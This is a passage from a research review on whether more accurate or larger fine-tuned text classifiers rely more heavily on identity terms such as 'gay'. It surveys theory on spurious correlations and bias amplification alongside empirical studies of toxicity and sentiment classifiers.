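In text, a similar test would be to move an identity term into an unrelated comment and check whether the score still follows the label of the original comment. If the spurious part doesn't affect the model's score, $C$ is zero.

When there are more training examples than features and no penalty, $C$ is zero on average. Adding a small penalty lowers the error on test data from the same distribution as the training data, and raises $C$. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, when examples sufficiently outnumber features, the penalty with the lowest test error lies in a range where $C$ is positive and still rises as the penalty grows. The proof assumes that the data are normally distributed and that the core features are uncorrelated with one another and have equal variance.

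A penalty on squared weights can shift weight onto a spurious feature, because splitting a weight between two correlated features incurs a smaller penalty than putting it all on one. For example, suppose a core feature and a spurious feature each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the label depends only on the core feature. The correct weights are 1 and 0, but with an effective penalty of 0.1 they become about 0.81 and 0.14. On test data with the same correlation, the spurious feature makes up for much of the weight the core feature has lost, so the model becomes less sensitive to noise and loses little accuracy.

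Large models can behave as if they had such a penalty even when the developer adds none. Bombari and Mondelli prove this for a network with a very wide layer of fixed random features, in which training changes only the final weights. With no explicit penalty, its predictions approach those of linear regression with a penalty of

$$\tilde{\lambda} = \frac{2d}{n}\cdot\frac{\tilde{\mu}^2}{\mu_1^2}$$

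Here $2d$ is the number of input features, $n$ is the number of training examples, and the second fraction measures how far the network's activation function departs from a straight line. The built-in penalty shrinks as examples are added, so more data weakens the effect in this theory, as it does in Leino and colleagues' simulations. The team's experiments used artificial data and images of coloured digits, boats and trucks, so the size of the effect in a fine-tuned language model is unknown.

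### Large models that memorise the exceptions

An overparameterised model has more than enough parameters to fit every training example, including those that contradict a shortcut. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) found that such models can have lower average error than smaller ones but much higher error on the group where the shortcut fails.

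One of their tasks was to decide whether a celebrity in a photograph was blond. Few of the blond people in the training data were men, so gender was a useful shortcut. The team gave extra weight to examples from small groups by dividing each example's loss by its group's share of the data. The narrowest network had a test error of 25.6% on its worst group. As they widened the network, average error fell, but the worst group's error rose above 60%. In a bird-recognition task where the background was the shortcut, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and the best model that fitted all the training data had 42.4%.

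Sagawa and colleagues explain this by counting the exceptions that a model has to memorise. In their artificial dataset, a spurious feature matched the label in 90% of 3,000 training examples. A model that relies on it must memorise the other 300. The core features were much noisier, and even the best use of them would misclassify about 16% of the examples, so a model that relies on them must memorise about 480. Each memorised example requires extra weight, and gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest weights among those that fit all the data. Simplified, the limits that the team prove for a linear model are

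$$\|w_{\text{spurious}}\|^2 \le a + b\,n_{\min} \qquad\qquad \|w_{\text{core}}\|^2 \ge c\,n$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the number of examples that contradict the shortcut, $n$ is the total number of examples, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. The first quantity is the size of the smallest weights that fit the data using the spurious feature without the core feature, and the second is the size of any weights that do the reverse. When exceptions are rare, the spurious solution is smaller.

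A small model can't memorise the exceptions, so when they are given extra weight it has to use the core features. In the artificial data, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, and the largest models levelled off at about 55%. When the team made the groups equal in size, so that the shortcut would have left 1,500 exceptions, larger models no longer did worse on any group.

This is evidence for version (b) within a family of models, but only on images and artificial data, and only with the extra weighting. Sagawa and colleagues found high worst-group error at every model size with ordinary training, which is how developers usually fine-tune text classifiers.

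Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, examined ordinary training more widely and included a text task. They fine-tuned BERT models of different sizes on MultiNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. Larger pretrained models had lower worst-group error, but size made little difference when the team trained the same architectures from scratch. Results on bird photographs were similar, while the size of pretrained models hardly mattered for two celebrity-photograph tasks. Increasing model size never clearly hurt the worst group under ordinary training, so Sagawa and colleagues' result does not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning. But MultiNLI does not test identity terms, and worst-group error is only indirect evidence of reliance.

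### Simple features come first

Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones, which researchers call simplicity bias. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, analyse the first steps of training in a network with two layers. After $t$ steps, the contributions of a core feature and a spurious feature to the output for a class are approximately

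$$\text{core} \propto t\,\|v_c\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{spurious} \propto t\,\|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}$$

Here $\|v_c\|$ and $\|v_s\|$ are the strengths of the two signals, $n_c$ is the number of examples in the class, and $n_{c,s}$ and $n_{c',s}$ are the numbers of examples with the spurious feature inside and outside the class. Suppose that 450 of 500 bird pictures and 50 of 500 other pictures have a sky background. The count for the sky is 450 − 50 = 400, and the count for the bird is 500. The sky therefore contributes more than the bird in these early steps if its signal is more than about 12% stronger.

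A network that learns a spurious feature early can keep relying on it. Yang and colleagues prove that if the spurious feature has much less noise relative to its strength than the core feature does, the network's output for most examples soon depends almost entirely on the spurious one. This can happen even when the core feature predicts the class better. In their experiment with coloured digits, the output for one class depended almost exclusively on the colour red during the first two passes through the training data.

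An identity term is a simple feature in this sense, because a word is either present or absent, whereas hostility can be expressed in many ways. Chiang (2021), in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*, built a toy version with one feature that had two possible values and usually matched the label, and another that had up to 500 and always determined it. A one-layer network needed 11,127 training steps on average to reach perfect accuracy when the simple feature matched the label 96% of the time, and 576 when the simple feature carried no information. During the extra steps, accuracy tended to stay at the level achievable with the simple feature alone.

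Pretraining can counteract this. Because BERT was pretrained largely to predict hidden words, it can estimate from context how likely a word such as "gay" is to appear. Chiang proves that, under certain assumptions, this estimate is at least as informative about the label as the word itself, and as easy to learn from. A classifier can then use the context without first having to stop relying on an easier cue.

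Chiang tested the idea on hate-speech data, using a training set in which every hateful text contained an identity term. A network without this pretraining wrongly flagged 46.3% of harmless texts that mentioned minority identities, compared with 25.1% for a network pretrained on the same training texts. Overall accuracy was similar, at 83.9% without pretraining and 83.1% with it. When the pretraining never hid identity terms, so that the network did not practise predicting them from context, the false-positive rate was 32.5%. This is direct evidence about text and identity terms, but the training set deliberately exaggerated the correlation between identity terms and hate speech. In a preliminary experiment on the full data, the network without pretraining showed little of the bias.

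The amount of pretraining also affects which features a model relies on. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) took versions of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, with different amounts of pretraining and fine-tuned them on sentences whose labels fitted two rules equally well. One rule was grammatical, such as whether the main verb ended in "-ing", and the other was superficial, such as whether the sentence contained "the". They tested the models on sentences where the two rules gave different labels. Models with little pretraining could detect the grammatical features but usually followed the superficial rule. Only the version pretrained on about 30 billion words followed the grammatical rule with some regularity. Adding a few fine-tuning examples that contradicted the superficial rule, at most 1% of the total, also made models more likely to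 follow the grammatical one, and models with more pretraining needed fewer of these examples.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, a 2023 paper that builds on work by Lovering and colleagues, describes their finding that a feature's influence after fine-tuning depends on how easily the pretrained model can extract it and on how much evidence the fine-tuning data provide. Better pretraining can therefore lower reliance on identity terms by making meaning easier to extract, though the terms remain easy to detect.

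### Amplification as accuracy and capacity change

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, varied many of these factors one at a time. They divided images of objects into two classes and inverted some of the images, so that inverted and non-inverted images acted as two groups. They also controlled how strongly group and class were correlated. In one setting, 80% of the non-inverted images belonged to the positive class. A model that put 84% of them in that class would amplify the bias by 4 percentage points. Unlike Leino and colleagues' measure, this one compares predictions with labels within each group. A perfectly accurate model would score zero on both measures.

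As the networks became deeper or wider, accuracy rose throughout, but amplification first fell and then rose. The researchers suggest that a very small network has to use whatever is easiest to detect, here the inversion, while a very large one can detect both the object and the inversion and uses the inversion to become more confident. A comparison of only a few models could therefore have found that amplification falls as accuracy rises, or that it increases, depending on the sizes of the networks.

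The weight penalty results gave some support to version (c). Accuracy was highest with a penalty of 0.00019, and amplification was lowest with 0.00052, so a developer who tuned only for accuracy would have accepted some avoidable amplification. Here the penalty that maximised accuracy was too weak to minimise amplification, whereas in Bombari and Mondelli's linear models, strengthening the penalty up to the value that maximised accuracy increased reliance. Both results show a drawback of tuning for accuracy alone, but they give no general rule about whether to strengthen or weaken the penalty.

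Within a single training run, amplification was high at first, declined as accuracy improved, and rose slightly near the end. Hall and colleagues then swapped the roles, so that the network had to recognise whether the image was inverted and the object determined the group. In the early stages of training, this network reduced the bias instead of amplifying it. They also blended two pictures into one, one indicating the class and the other the group, and varied which was more visible. The networks amplified the bias mainly when the group was easier to recognise than the class. Beyond a certain point, more training data lowered amplification, but very small training sets also produced little, perhaps because the networks memorised accidental details and never learned the real correlation.

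A more recent theory asks when training one model on two groups widens the gap between them. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, build on a comparison from Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*. Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the expected errors on the two groups. The measure is the gap for a joint model $f$ divided by the gap for separate models $f_1$ and $f_2$, each trained on one group:

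$$\text{ADD} = \frac{|R_2(f) - R_1(f)|}{|R_2(f_2) - R_1(f_1)|}$$

If separate models have errors of 0.10 and 0.14 on two groups, and the joint model has errors of 0.10 and 0.18, the gap is 0.04 for the separate models and 0.08 for the joint model, so the ratio is 2. Any ratio above 1 counts as amplification. The ratio captures differences in difficulty between groups, so it can exceed 1 without any spurious correlation. It can also be large when both gaps are tiny.

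Subramonian and colleagues derive formulas for the errors in penalised linear regression, with and without a random layer whose width stands for model size. Models with more parameters than training examples generally amplified the gap, especially with weaker penalties or longer training. Models with fewer parameters than examples generally reduced it. In some exceptions near the boundary between these cases, the joint model reduced the gap early in training and amplified it later. The researchers suggest that a particular stopping point or penalty may be best for avoiding amplification.

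Joint training can also help the harder group. In an experiment with coloured digits, 25% of the green digits and 5% of the red ones had wrong training labels. A model trained only on green digits did badly, but a joint model could learn the shapes from the cleaner red examples and apply them to both colours. The gap between the colours was much smaller than with separate models. The formulas assume linear models and normally distributed features. They describe errors on groups, so they apply to identity terms only if a term marks a group whose texts are harder to classify.

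### When to expect more reliance, and when less

| Condition | Expected reliance or amplification | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The group is easier to recognise than the class | Higher, especially early in training | Theory of two-layer networks; images |
| Few training examples for the number of features | Higher | Linear models; very small image datasets were an exception |
| The developer tunes the penalty only for accuracy | Somewhat higher | Linear regression; images |
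| A larger model, with extra weight on small groups | Higher if exceptions are rare | Linear models; images |
| A larger pretrained model, with ordinary training | Lower or unchanged | Images; sentence pairs |
| More or better-targeted pretraining | Lower | Text, including identity terms |

Identity terms are easy to detect and many training sets contain few harmless uses of them, which favours reliance on these terms in fine-tuned toxicity classifiers. Pretraining works against that reliance by making the rest of the text easier to interpret. The table's only evidence from text comes from sentence pairs, grammatical tests and one hate-speech dataset, and all of it points towards lower or unchanged reliance.

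More data, better pretraining and a larger model mainly reduce reliance on shortcuts and weight beyond what the data support. They do not correct bias in the labels. Bansal and Sharma estimate that the word "gay" adds 22 percentage points to the chance of a toxic label. On that estimate, a classifier that had learned an effect of 30 points would become more accurate by lowering it to 22, and one that had learned 10 by raising it to 22. All three changes would bring both classifiers closer to 22, even if that figure reflects biased labels.

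## What comparisons of trained classifiers found

Version (b) is the claim that top-scoring models rely on identity terms more than weaker ones do. The largest comparison relevant to this claim used a competition in which every team's program runs on the same test set.

### Consistent differences and large differences

In SemEval-2018 Task 1, 50 teams submitted programs that rated, from 0 to 1, how much anger, fear, joy or sadness a tweet expressed, or how positive it was. The organisers ranked the programs by how closely their ratings followed human ratings. For *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) had the teams run the same programs on a second set of sentences. The teams learned only afterwards that this set was a test for bias.

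The second set, called the Equity Evaluation Corpus, contains 8,640 sentences built from 11 templates, such as "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking". Sentences from the same template mention different people. Some replace "my mom" with "my dad", and others replace a name common among African Americans, such as "Latisha", with one common among European Americans, such as "Amanda". For each of the 219 submissions, Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared 1,584 pairs of scores for gender and 144 for race. They counted a submission as biased if it scored one group higher on average and the difference was statistically significant.

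On the four emotion tasks, about 75% of submissions consistently scored one gender higher, and on the positivity task 86% did. For race, the shares ranged from 76% to 92%. Most submissions rated anger, fear and sadness higher in sentences with African American names, and joy and positivity higher in sentences with European American names. The submissions predate BERT, so they are evidence about language classifiers in general, not about fine-tuned ones.

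Most of the submissions without a significant gender difference ranked poorly on the real tweets. That seems to support (b), since the weak programs look fair and the good ones biased. The sizes of the differences suggest otherwise:

| Task | Submissions with no significant gender difference | Their average difference | Average difference in the other submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 12 of 46 | 0.042–0.043 | 0.010–0.019 |
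| Fear | 11 of 46 | 0.041–0.043 | 0.014–0.025 |
| Joy | 12 of 45 | 0.048–0.049 | 0.008–0.024 |
| Sadness | 12 of 46 | 0.040–0.042 | 0.011–0.023 |
| Positivity | 5 of 36 | 0.018–0.020 | 0.012–0.023 |

(Each cell gives a range because Kiritchenko and Mohammad averaged the pairs in which the female version scored higher separately from those in which the male version did.) On all four emotion tasks, changing the person's gender changed the scores of the supposedly unbiased submissions more than those of the others.

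The two results are compatible because the test depends on consistency as well as size. It calculates

$$t = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average difference between the female and male versions, $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences, and $n$ is the number of pairs. Kiritchenko and Mohammad used a strict threshold because they ran 438 tests, and $t$ has to exceed about 3.9 to pass it. With 1,584 pairs, an average difference of one-tenth of $s$ is enough.

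A hypothetical program tends to rate the female version slightly higher, with an average difference of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.01. Its $t$ is about 20, so it counts as biased. A second program rates the female version higher on some pairs and lower on others, with an average difference of 0.002 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Its $t$ is about 1.6, so it counts as unbiased. Yet changing the gender moves the second program's score by 0.04 on a typical pair, and the first program's by only 0.009.

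The second program therefore relies more on the identity term. Its errors cancel out over many texts, while the first program's errors add up to a small, steady disadvantage for one group. The second program may simply be noisy, and its output might change just as much if "my aunt" replaced "my sister". In either case, passing the test is poor evidence that a weak program treats men and women alike.

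Whether a difference is statistically significant also depends on the number of sentence pairs. When Kiritchenko and Mohammad kept only the sentences without emotion words, 44 gender pairs remained. On the anger task, the number of submissions with no significant difference rose from 12 of 46 to 43, although the average differences barely changed.

They also measured each submission's spread, the distance between its largest and smallest difference across all pairs. For gender, some spreads were as large as 0.57. The top 10 or 15 submissions, depending on the task, tended to have smaller spreads than those of medium to low rank, which is evidence against (b). Some of the worst submissions also had small spreads, perhaps because a program that gives nearly every sentence the same score will have only small differences within pairs. For race, the top 13 submissions had smaller spreads on the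 positivity task, but there was no such pattern on the emotion tasks.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad conclude that gender bias is even more common among the submissions that performed well, but their counts give this little support. Among the top five submissions on each task, 5 of 25 (20%) had no significant gender difference, compared with 52 of 219 (24%) overall. Three of those five were on anger, one was on joy and one was on sadness.

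### Similar accuracy, different error gaps

Fine-tuned models can differ widely in how they treat groups even when their accuracy is nearly equal. In *Your fairness may vary*, Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned 14 pretrained models, from ALBERT (12 million parameters) to DeBERTa-large (400 million), to detect toxic text. The datasets were Jigsaw, which has roughly two million online comments from the same source as CivilComments, and HateXplain, which has about 19,000 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab. For each model, the team kept the version with the highest accuracy on held-out data, the kind of selection critics call over-optimising.

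They then used the equalised odds difference to compare texts that mention religion with texts that don't, and did the same for race and gender. They measured performance mainly by balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on toxic texts and its accuracy on harmless ones, because a classifier that labelled every Jigsaw comment harmless would be about 92% accurate.

The equalised odds difference varied between models by up to 0.10 on Jigsaw and 0.15 on HateXplain, while balanced accuracy varied less. The models had no consistent ranking. For religion, ELECTRA-large had the best combination of the two measures on Jigsaw, and DistilBERT, one of the smallest models, had the best on HateXplain. For race on Jigsaw, RoBERTa had better balanced accuracy than SqueezeBERT, a model less than half its size, but a similar equalised odds difference.

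Retraining the same model could affect fairness as much as choosing another one. In fine-tuning, a random seed sets the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. Baldini and colleagues trained each model with 11 seeds. On HateXplain, DeBERTa-large's balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, but its equalised odds difference for religion ran from 0.11 to 0.30. Depending on the seed, it was among the fairest models in the comparison or among the least fair. Training each model once is therefore not enough to show whether a difference between models is real or due to chance.

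Part of the reason is that few test texts mention any one topic. In HateXplain's test set, 468 of the 1,924 texts mention religion. Some of those are toxic and the rest are harmless, so the smaller group has at most 234 texts. Changing 24 classifications in that group would move its error rate by at least 10 percentage points, but overall accuracy by at most about 1.2 points.

Baldini and colleagues also correlated model size with equalised odds difference across all seeds. The correlation was −0.357 on Jigsaw and −0.188 on HateXplain, so larger models tended to have slightly smaller gaps. Size explained about 13% and 4% of the variation in those gaps, respectively. Because size is a rough stand-in for accuracy, these figures are indirect evidence on (b).

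When the team varied the amount of Jigsaw training data, the equalised odds difference generally kept shrinking after accuracy had levelled off. This agrees with Leino and colleagues' finding that the overestimation of weak features shrinks as the training set grows. On HateXplain, accuracy had not levelled off even with the most training data, and the equalised odds difference went up and down.

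The team also narrowed some gaps without retraining, by adjusting a finished model's scores. For BERT on Jigsaw, one such method cut the equalised odds difference from 0.18 to 0.08 for religion and from 0.10 to 0.05 for gender, but only from 0.10 to 0.09 for race. For comments that mention LGBT people, it stayed at 0.15. The team reports that halving the religion gap lowered accuracy by about 2%. High accuracy therefore did not require gaps as large as the original BERT model's.

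Error gaps in natural texts can mislead, however, because texts about different topics also differ in other ways. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, avoided this by using 421 templates from HateCheck, a published suite of short hateful and harmless statements. Each template appears in seven versions that differ only in the group they mention. Their four classifiers were general language models that followed a prompt, with no fine-tuning for the task:

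| Model | Balanced accuracy on HateCheck | Hateful templates on which the verdict changed with the group |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 96.6% | 6.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 96.5% | 2.2% |
| Hy4 Preview | 95.9% | 10.5% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 95.3% | 0.9% |

The least accurate model was the most consistent, but the accuracies are too close together for their order to mean much. The most common fault was missing hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups. For Hy4, the gap was 8.3 percentage points. Differences between groups in false positives largely disappeared when Wang and Song compared identical sentences. Those differences came from slurs that a group has reclaimed for its own use, which the suite includes only for some groups. Some of the gaps that Baldini and colleagues measured could likewise come from the mix of texts about each topic.

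False positives remain common in some detectors. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) reports that all but one of the hate-speech detectors it tested performed badly on texts about gay people. The exception was a BERT model trained on HateXplain. Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring service, correctly flagged 87 of these texts as hateful and wrongly flagged 508. One text that the detectors got wrong began "Gay people are awesome". These results are evidence for version (a), that high-scoring models rely on identity terms at all, but they don't isolate the effect of the word "gay" because there was no version of each text with that word swapped for comparison.

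### When accuracy varies more widely

A link between accuracy and reliance should be easier to see among models whose accuracies are further apart. In *Gender Bias in BERT*, Jentzsch and Turan (2023) fine-tuned seven pretrained models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and their accuracies ranged from 69.3% to 83.6%. They made two versions of each test review, one with all the gendered words male and one with them all female, and recorded the difference in score. The average difference, which they call total bias, shows whether a classifier tends to score one gender's version higher. Absolute bias is the average size of the difference regardless of direction, which makes it the better measure of reliance.

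They trained on the original reviews, on reviews with the gendered words removed, and on a balanced set with a male and a female version of every review. They also used three lists of gendered words, with 5, 17 and 341 pairs. Of the 63 combinations, 57 showed a significant preference, 41 for the male version and 16 for the female.

Across the 63 classifiers, accuracy had a correlation of −0.481 with absolute bias, so more accurate classifiers tended to react less to the change of gender, which is the opposite of (b). The correlation between accuracy and total bias was 0.044, so accuracy had almost no relation to which gender a classifier preferred.

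The correlation is weaker evidence than the number 63 suggests. Jentzsch and Turan tested each classifier trained on the original reviews with all three word lists, so there were only 49 trained classifiers, all built on the same seven pretrained models. These are the results for training on the original reviews and testing with the longest word list:

| Pretrained model | Accuracy | Absolute bias |
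|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-base | 69.3% | 0.0089 |
| ALBERT-large | 78.4% | 0.0172 |
| BERT-large | 80.5% | 0.0082 |
| DistilBERT | 81.2% | 0.0047 |
| BERT-base | 81.8% | 0.0056 |
| RoBERTa-base | 81.8% | 0.0036 |
| RoBERTa-large | 82.0% | 0.0044 |

The three least accurate models had the largest biases. The other four had accuracies within a point of each other and showed no clear trend. The correlation may therefore reflect something about ALBERT and BERT-large that has little to do with accuracy.

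Differences in confidence could also produce such a correlation. If a gendered word shifts the log-odds by 0.1, a score of 50% moves by about 2.5 percentage points and a score of 95% by about 0.5. If the more accurate classifiers also gave more extreme scores, they would look less biased even if the word shifted their log-odds by the same amount.

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) varied the accuracy of a single model, RoBERTa, by damaging it. They fine-tuned it to detect toxic Wikipedia comments, starting from the normal pretrained model, from versions with random noise added to its word representations, and from a version with no pretraining. Accuracy was 94.3% for the normal model, 93.1% and 80.4% with two kinds of noise, and 67.4% without pretraining. For each of 50 identity terms, they measured how much more often the classifier wrongly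 flagged harmless comments containing the term than harmless comments in general.

The bias against the median term was modestly smaller in the damaged models, which gives (b) some support. But the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not shrink and in some cases may have grown. The measure of bias is also a ratio, and its maximum is lower for classifiers that make more mistakes. A classifier that wrongly flags 2% of all harmless comments can flag those with a particular term up to 50 times as often, while one that wrongly flags 30% can flag them at most 3.3 times as often. So a damaged model that makes more mistakes overall can appear less biased without relying on identity terms any less.

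A similar problem affects a result about court cases. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) prompted eight language models with tasks from 12 datasets, including European Court of Human Rights cases. They scored the models on the court cases by macro-F1, an average over categories of a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. Three small Llama models scored 12.3% to 24.8%, varying between groups by 1.33 to 1.67 points. The stronger commercial models scored 46.0% to 60.2%, varying by 4.97 to 6.93 points.

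Mekky and colleagues suggest that better legal reasoning may make a model more sensitive to demographic attributes. However, a model that gets most cases wrong for everyone has little room to do worse for one group. As a share of the score, the variation was 5% to 14% for the Llama models and 8% to 15% for the commercial models, so most of the contrast between the two groups disappears. In a test on messages about stress, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's macro-F1 was comparable to the commercial models' but varied by 14.62 points when the researchers changed the demographic details. Mekky and colleagues themselves summarize their findings by saying that performance does not predict fairness.

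### Whether the bias comes from pretraining or fine-tuning

Jentzsch and Turan think most of the bias comes from pretraining, in which case a ranking of fine-tuned classifiers is mostly a comparison of pretrained models. Removing or balancing the gendered words in the film reviews had little consistent effect on the amount of bias, but switching to another pretrained model had more. Classifiers built on ALBERT had about twice the bias of those built on BERT or RoBERTa, and larger versions of a model were usually more biased than smaller ones.

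Judging by their figures, the fine-tuning data may matter more than they allow. In 15 of 21 comparisons, the total bias was closer to zero after training on the balanced reviews than on the original ones. With the longest word list, RoBERTa-base's total bias fell from 0.0020 to nearly zero, and BERT-base's fell from 0.0035 to 0.0005. The classifiers still reacted to gendered words, but in many cases they leaned less towards one gender. Balancing also doubled the number of training reviews, which could account for some of the change.

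Steed and colleagues changed the pretrained model and kept the fine-tuning data fixed. As well as the toxicity task, they had RoBERTa identify people's occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed. They subtracted gender associations from the model's word representations, at up to 50 times the method's normal strength. Before fine-tuning, this reduced the model's tendency to link occupations with "he" or "she". After fine-tuning, the biases were almost the same as without the method, with a correlation of 0.96 across 28 occupations. The classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to identify a surgeon correctly if the biography had originally used "he".

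A regression analysis also indicated that the fine-tuning data mattered more than the pretrained model. In the toxicity task, false positives rose by 6.3% with a 10% increase in the share of a term's mentions that were toxic, and by 3.7% with a one-standard-deviation increase in the pretrained model's negative associations with the term.

Yet Steed and colleagues also found, as Jentzsch and Turan did, that deleting words from the fine-tuning data does little to reduce bias in a pretrained model. They removed every comment that mentioned an identity term and fine-tuned RoBERTa on the rest. The pattern of bias across terms still had a correlation of 0.93 with the original pattern. They suggest that RoBERTa had learned from its pretraining text that "gay" often appears as an insult. A version without pretraining, fine-tuned on all the comments, had a correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell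 to 0.09 only when they removed both the pretraining and the comments that mentioned identity terms.

So either source can sustain the bias without the other, which largely reconciles the two studies. If removing one changes little, that doesn't prove that the other caused the bias. The tasks probably matter too. In toxicity data, identity terms are strongly linked to the label, so even a model that starts without the bias learns it during fine-tuning. Gendered words are probably much less closely linked to whether a film review is positive, so more of the remaining bias would come from pretraining.

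Results from Kiritchenko and Mohammad's competition also suggest that outside resources affect bias. A simple word-counting program trained only on the competition's tweets rated all four emotions slightly higher in sentences with European American names, whereas most submissions rated anger, fear and sadness higher in sentences with African American names. Many of those submissions used pretrained representations or word lists from elsewhere, and these resources may have reversed the bias learned from the tweets.

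### What a higher score can rest on

A model can also outperform others by using patterns unrelated to identity. *Does BERT Pay Attention to Cyberbullying?* (Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and colleagues, 2021) compared fine-tuned BERT with two older kinds of neural network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM, on five datasets of insults, racism, sexism, aggression and toxicity. BERT had the highest F1 score on all five, between 0.753 and 0.786. Its lead over the better of the two older networks ranged from about 4 points on aggressive Wikipedia comments to about 12 on insults.

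Elsafoury and colleagues calculated how much each word contributed to BERT's predictions in 1,000 test texts from each dataset, then averaged these attribution scores by part of speech. Auxiliary verbs such as "are", punctuation, determiners such as "the", prepositions and pronouns scored highest. The team had expected a model that detected bullying by meaning to depend more on nouns and adjectives. They conclude that BERT's success comes from quirks of syntax in the datasets, which may not hold in other data.

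That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Small words can carry meaning in an insult, as "you are" does, and the team did not test whether BERT failed when the syntax changed. They also calculated attributions only for BERT, so the older networks may have relied on similar patterns. Before training those networks, they removed punctuation and common words other than certain pronouns, but they left them in for BERT, so some of BERT's lead may come from having more of the text. None of the patterns they report involves identity terms, so the study shows how a shortcut might raise a score but doesn't bear directly on (b).

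### The direction of the evidence

| Study | Measure | Direction for version (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Kiritchenko and Mohammad | Significant gender difference | Appears to support it, but weak programs were often noisy |
| Kiritchenko and Mohammad | Spread of score differences | Against it near the top of the ranking on several tasks |
| Baldini and colleagues | Equalised odds difference | No consistent direction |
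| Wang and Song | Verdicts that change with the group | No consistent direction |
| Jentzsch and Turan | Average size of the score change | Against it, with a correlation of −0.481 |
| Steed and colleagues | Ratio of false-positive rates | Slight support for the median term, none for the worst-affected terms |
| Mekky and colleagues | Variation between groups in legal cases | Supports it in points, but much less as a share of the score |
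| Elsafoury and colleagues | Attribution by part of speech | None, because they measured only BERT |

Most of the evidence on accuracy in this table is correlational. The competition entries, Baldini and colleagues' 14 models, Jentzsch and Turan's seven and the prompted language models all differed in several ways at once, including their pretraining text and architecture. Steed and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which they changed the starting model and the fine-tuning data, and Baldini and colleagues ran controlled experiments with seeds, data size and score adjustment. But none of these researchers varied how strongly training or selection favoured accuracy, so their experiments do not test version (c), the claim that optimising for accuracy causes the reliance to grow.

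## Whether larger and newer models rely on identity more

Larger models usually score higher than smaller ones of the same design, so comparing sizes within a family is a fairer test of version (b) than comparing unrelated models. Tal, Magar and Schwartz (2022) made this comparison in *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?*, using eight models from the RoBERTa, DeBERTa and T5 families. They fine-tuned each model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it on Winogender, a set of paired sentences about people's occupations. In one pair, an engineer tells a client that "she" or "he" will need more time to finish a project. The pronoun refers to the engineer in both versions, so the right answer is the same. A model makes a gender error when it answers the two versions differently.

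### A larger share of fewer errors

In every family, the larger models were more accurate and made fewer gender errors. But gender errors usually made up a larger share of the errors that remained. Some followed a stereotype, such as misreading only the sentence about a female engineer, and others went against one:

| Model | Share of errors that are gendered | Follow a stereotype | Go against one |
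|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-base | 20% | 17% | 3% |
| DeBERTa-large | 32% | 29% | 3% |
| DeBERTa-xlarge | 41% | 41% | 0% |
| RoBERTa-base | 17% | 11% | 6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 22% | 21% | 1% |
| T5-base | 16% | 9% | 7% |
| T5-large | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| T5-3B | 17% | 16% | 1% |

Tal and colleagues conclude that larger models are more biased. However, a share can rise while the count falls. If $N$ is a model's total number of errors, the largest DeBERTa makes fewer gender errors than the smallest when

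$$0.41\,N_{\text{xlarge}} < 0.20\,N_{\text{base}}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \frac{N_{\text{xlarge}}}{N_{\text{base}}} < 0.49$$

The count did fall, so the largest model must have made less than half as many errors in total. Changing the pronoun changed fewer of its answers, which means it relied on gender less in this test. The share rose because its other errors fell by a larger proportion.

The direction of the errors is less reassuring. Suppose DeBERTa-base made 100 errors and DeBERTa-xlarge made either 40 or 30 (these totals are invented):

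| | Base, 100 errors | Xlarge, 40 errors | Xlarge, 30 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender errors | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| Follow a stereotype | 17 | 16 | 12 |
| Go against one | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference | 14 | 16 | 12 |

With 40 errors, the larger model reacts to gender less often than the smaller one, but its errors lean slightly more towards the stereotype overall. With 30 errors, it reacts less often and its errors also lean less towards the stereotype. The same issue arose in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's competition, where the noisier programs reacted more to gender but their differences tended to cancel out.

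Before any fine-tuning, Tal and colleagues also had RoBERTa and T5 fill in the missing pronoun in sentences of the form "[blank] worked as a nurse". The larger versions more strongly favored the pronoun that matched US employment statistics. Apart from the occupation, these sentences contain no clue to the person's gender, so they measure how well a model has learned the stereotype. A larger model can have learned the stereotype better and still use it less when the rest of the sentence provides better evidence.

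### Size before and after fine-tuning

Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*, studied the two stages separately by pretraining BERT themselves. They used four model sizes, from 11 million to 110 million parameters, and pretrained each size on Wikipedia, on text from Common Crawl (a large scrape of the web), and on both.

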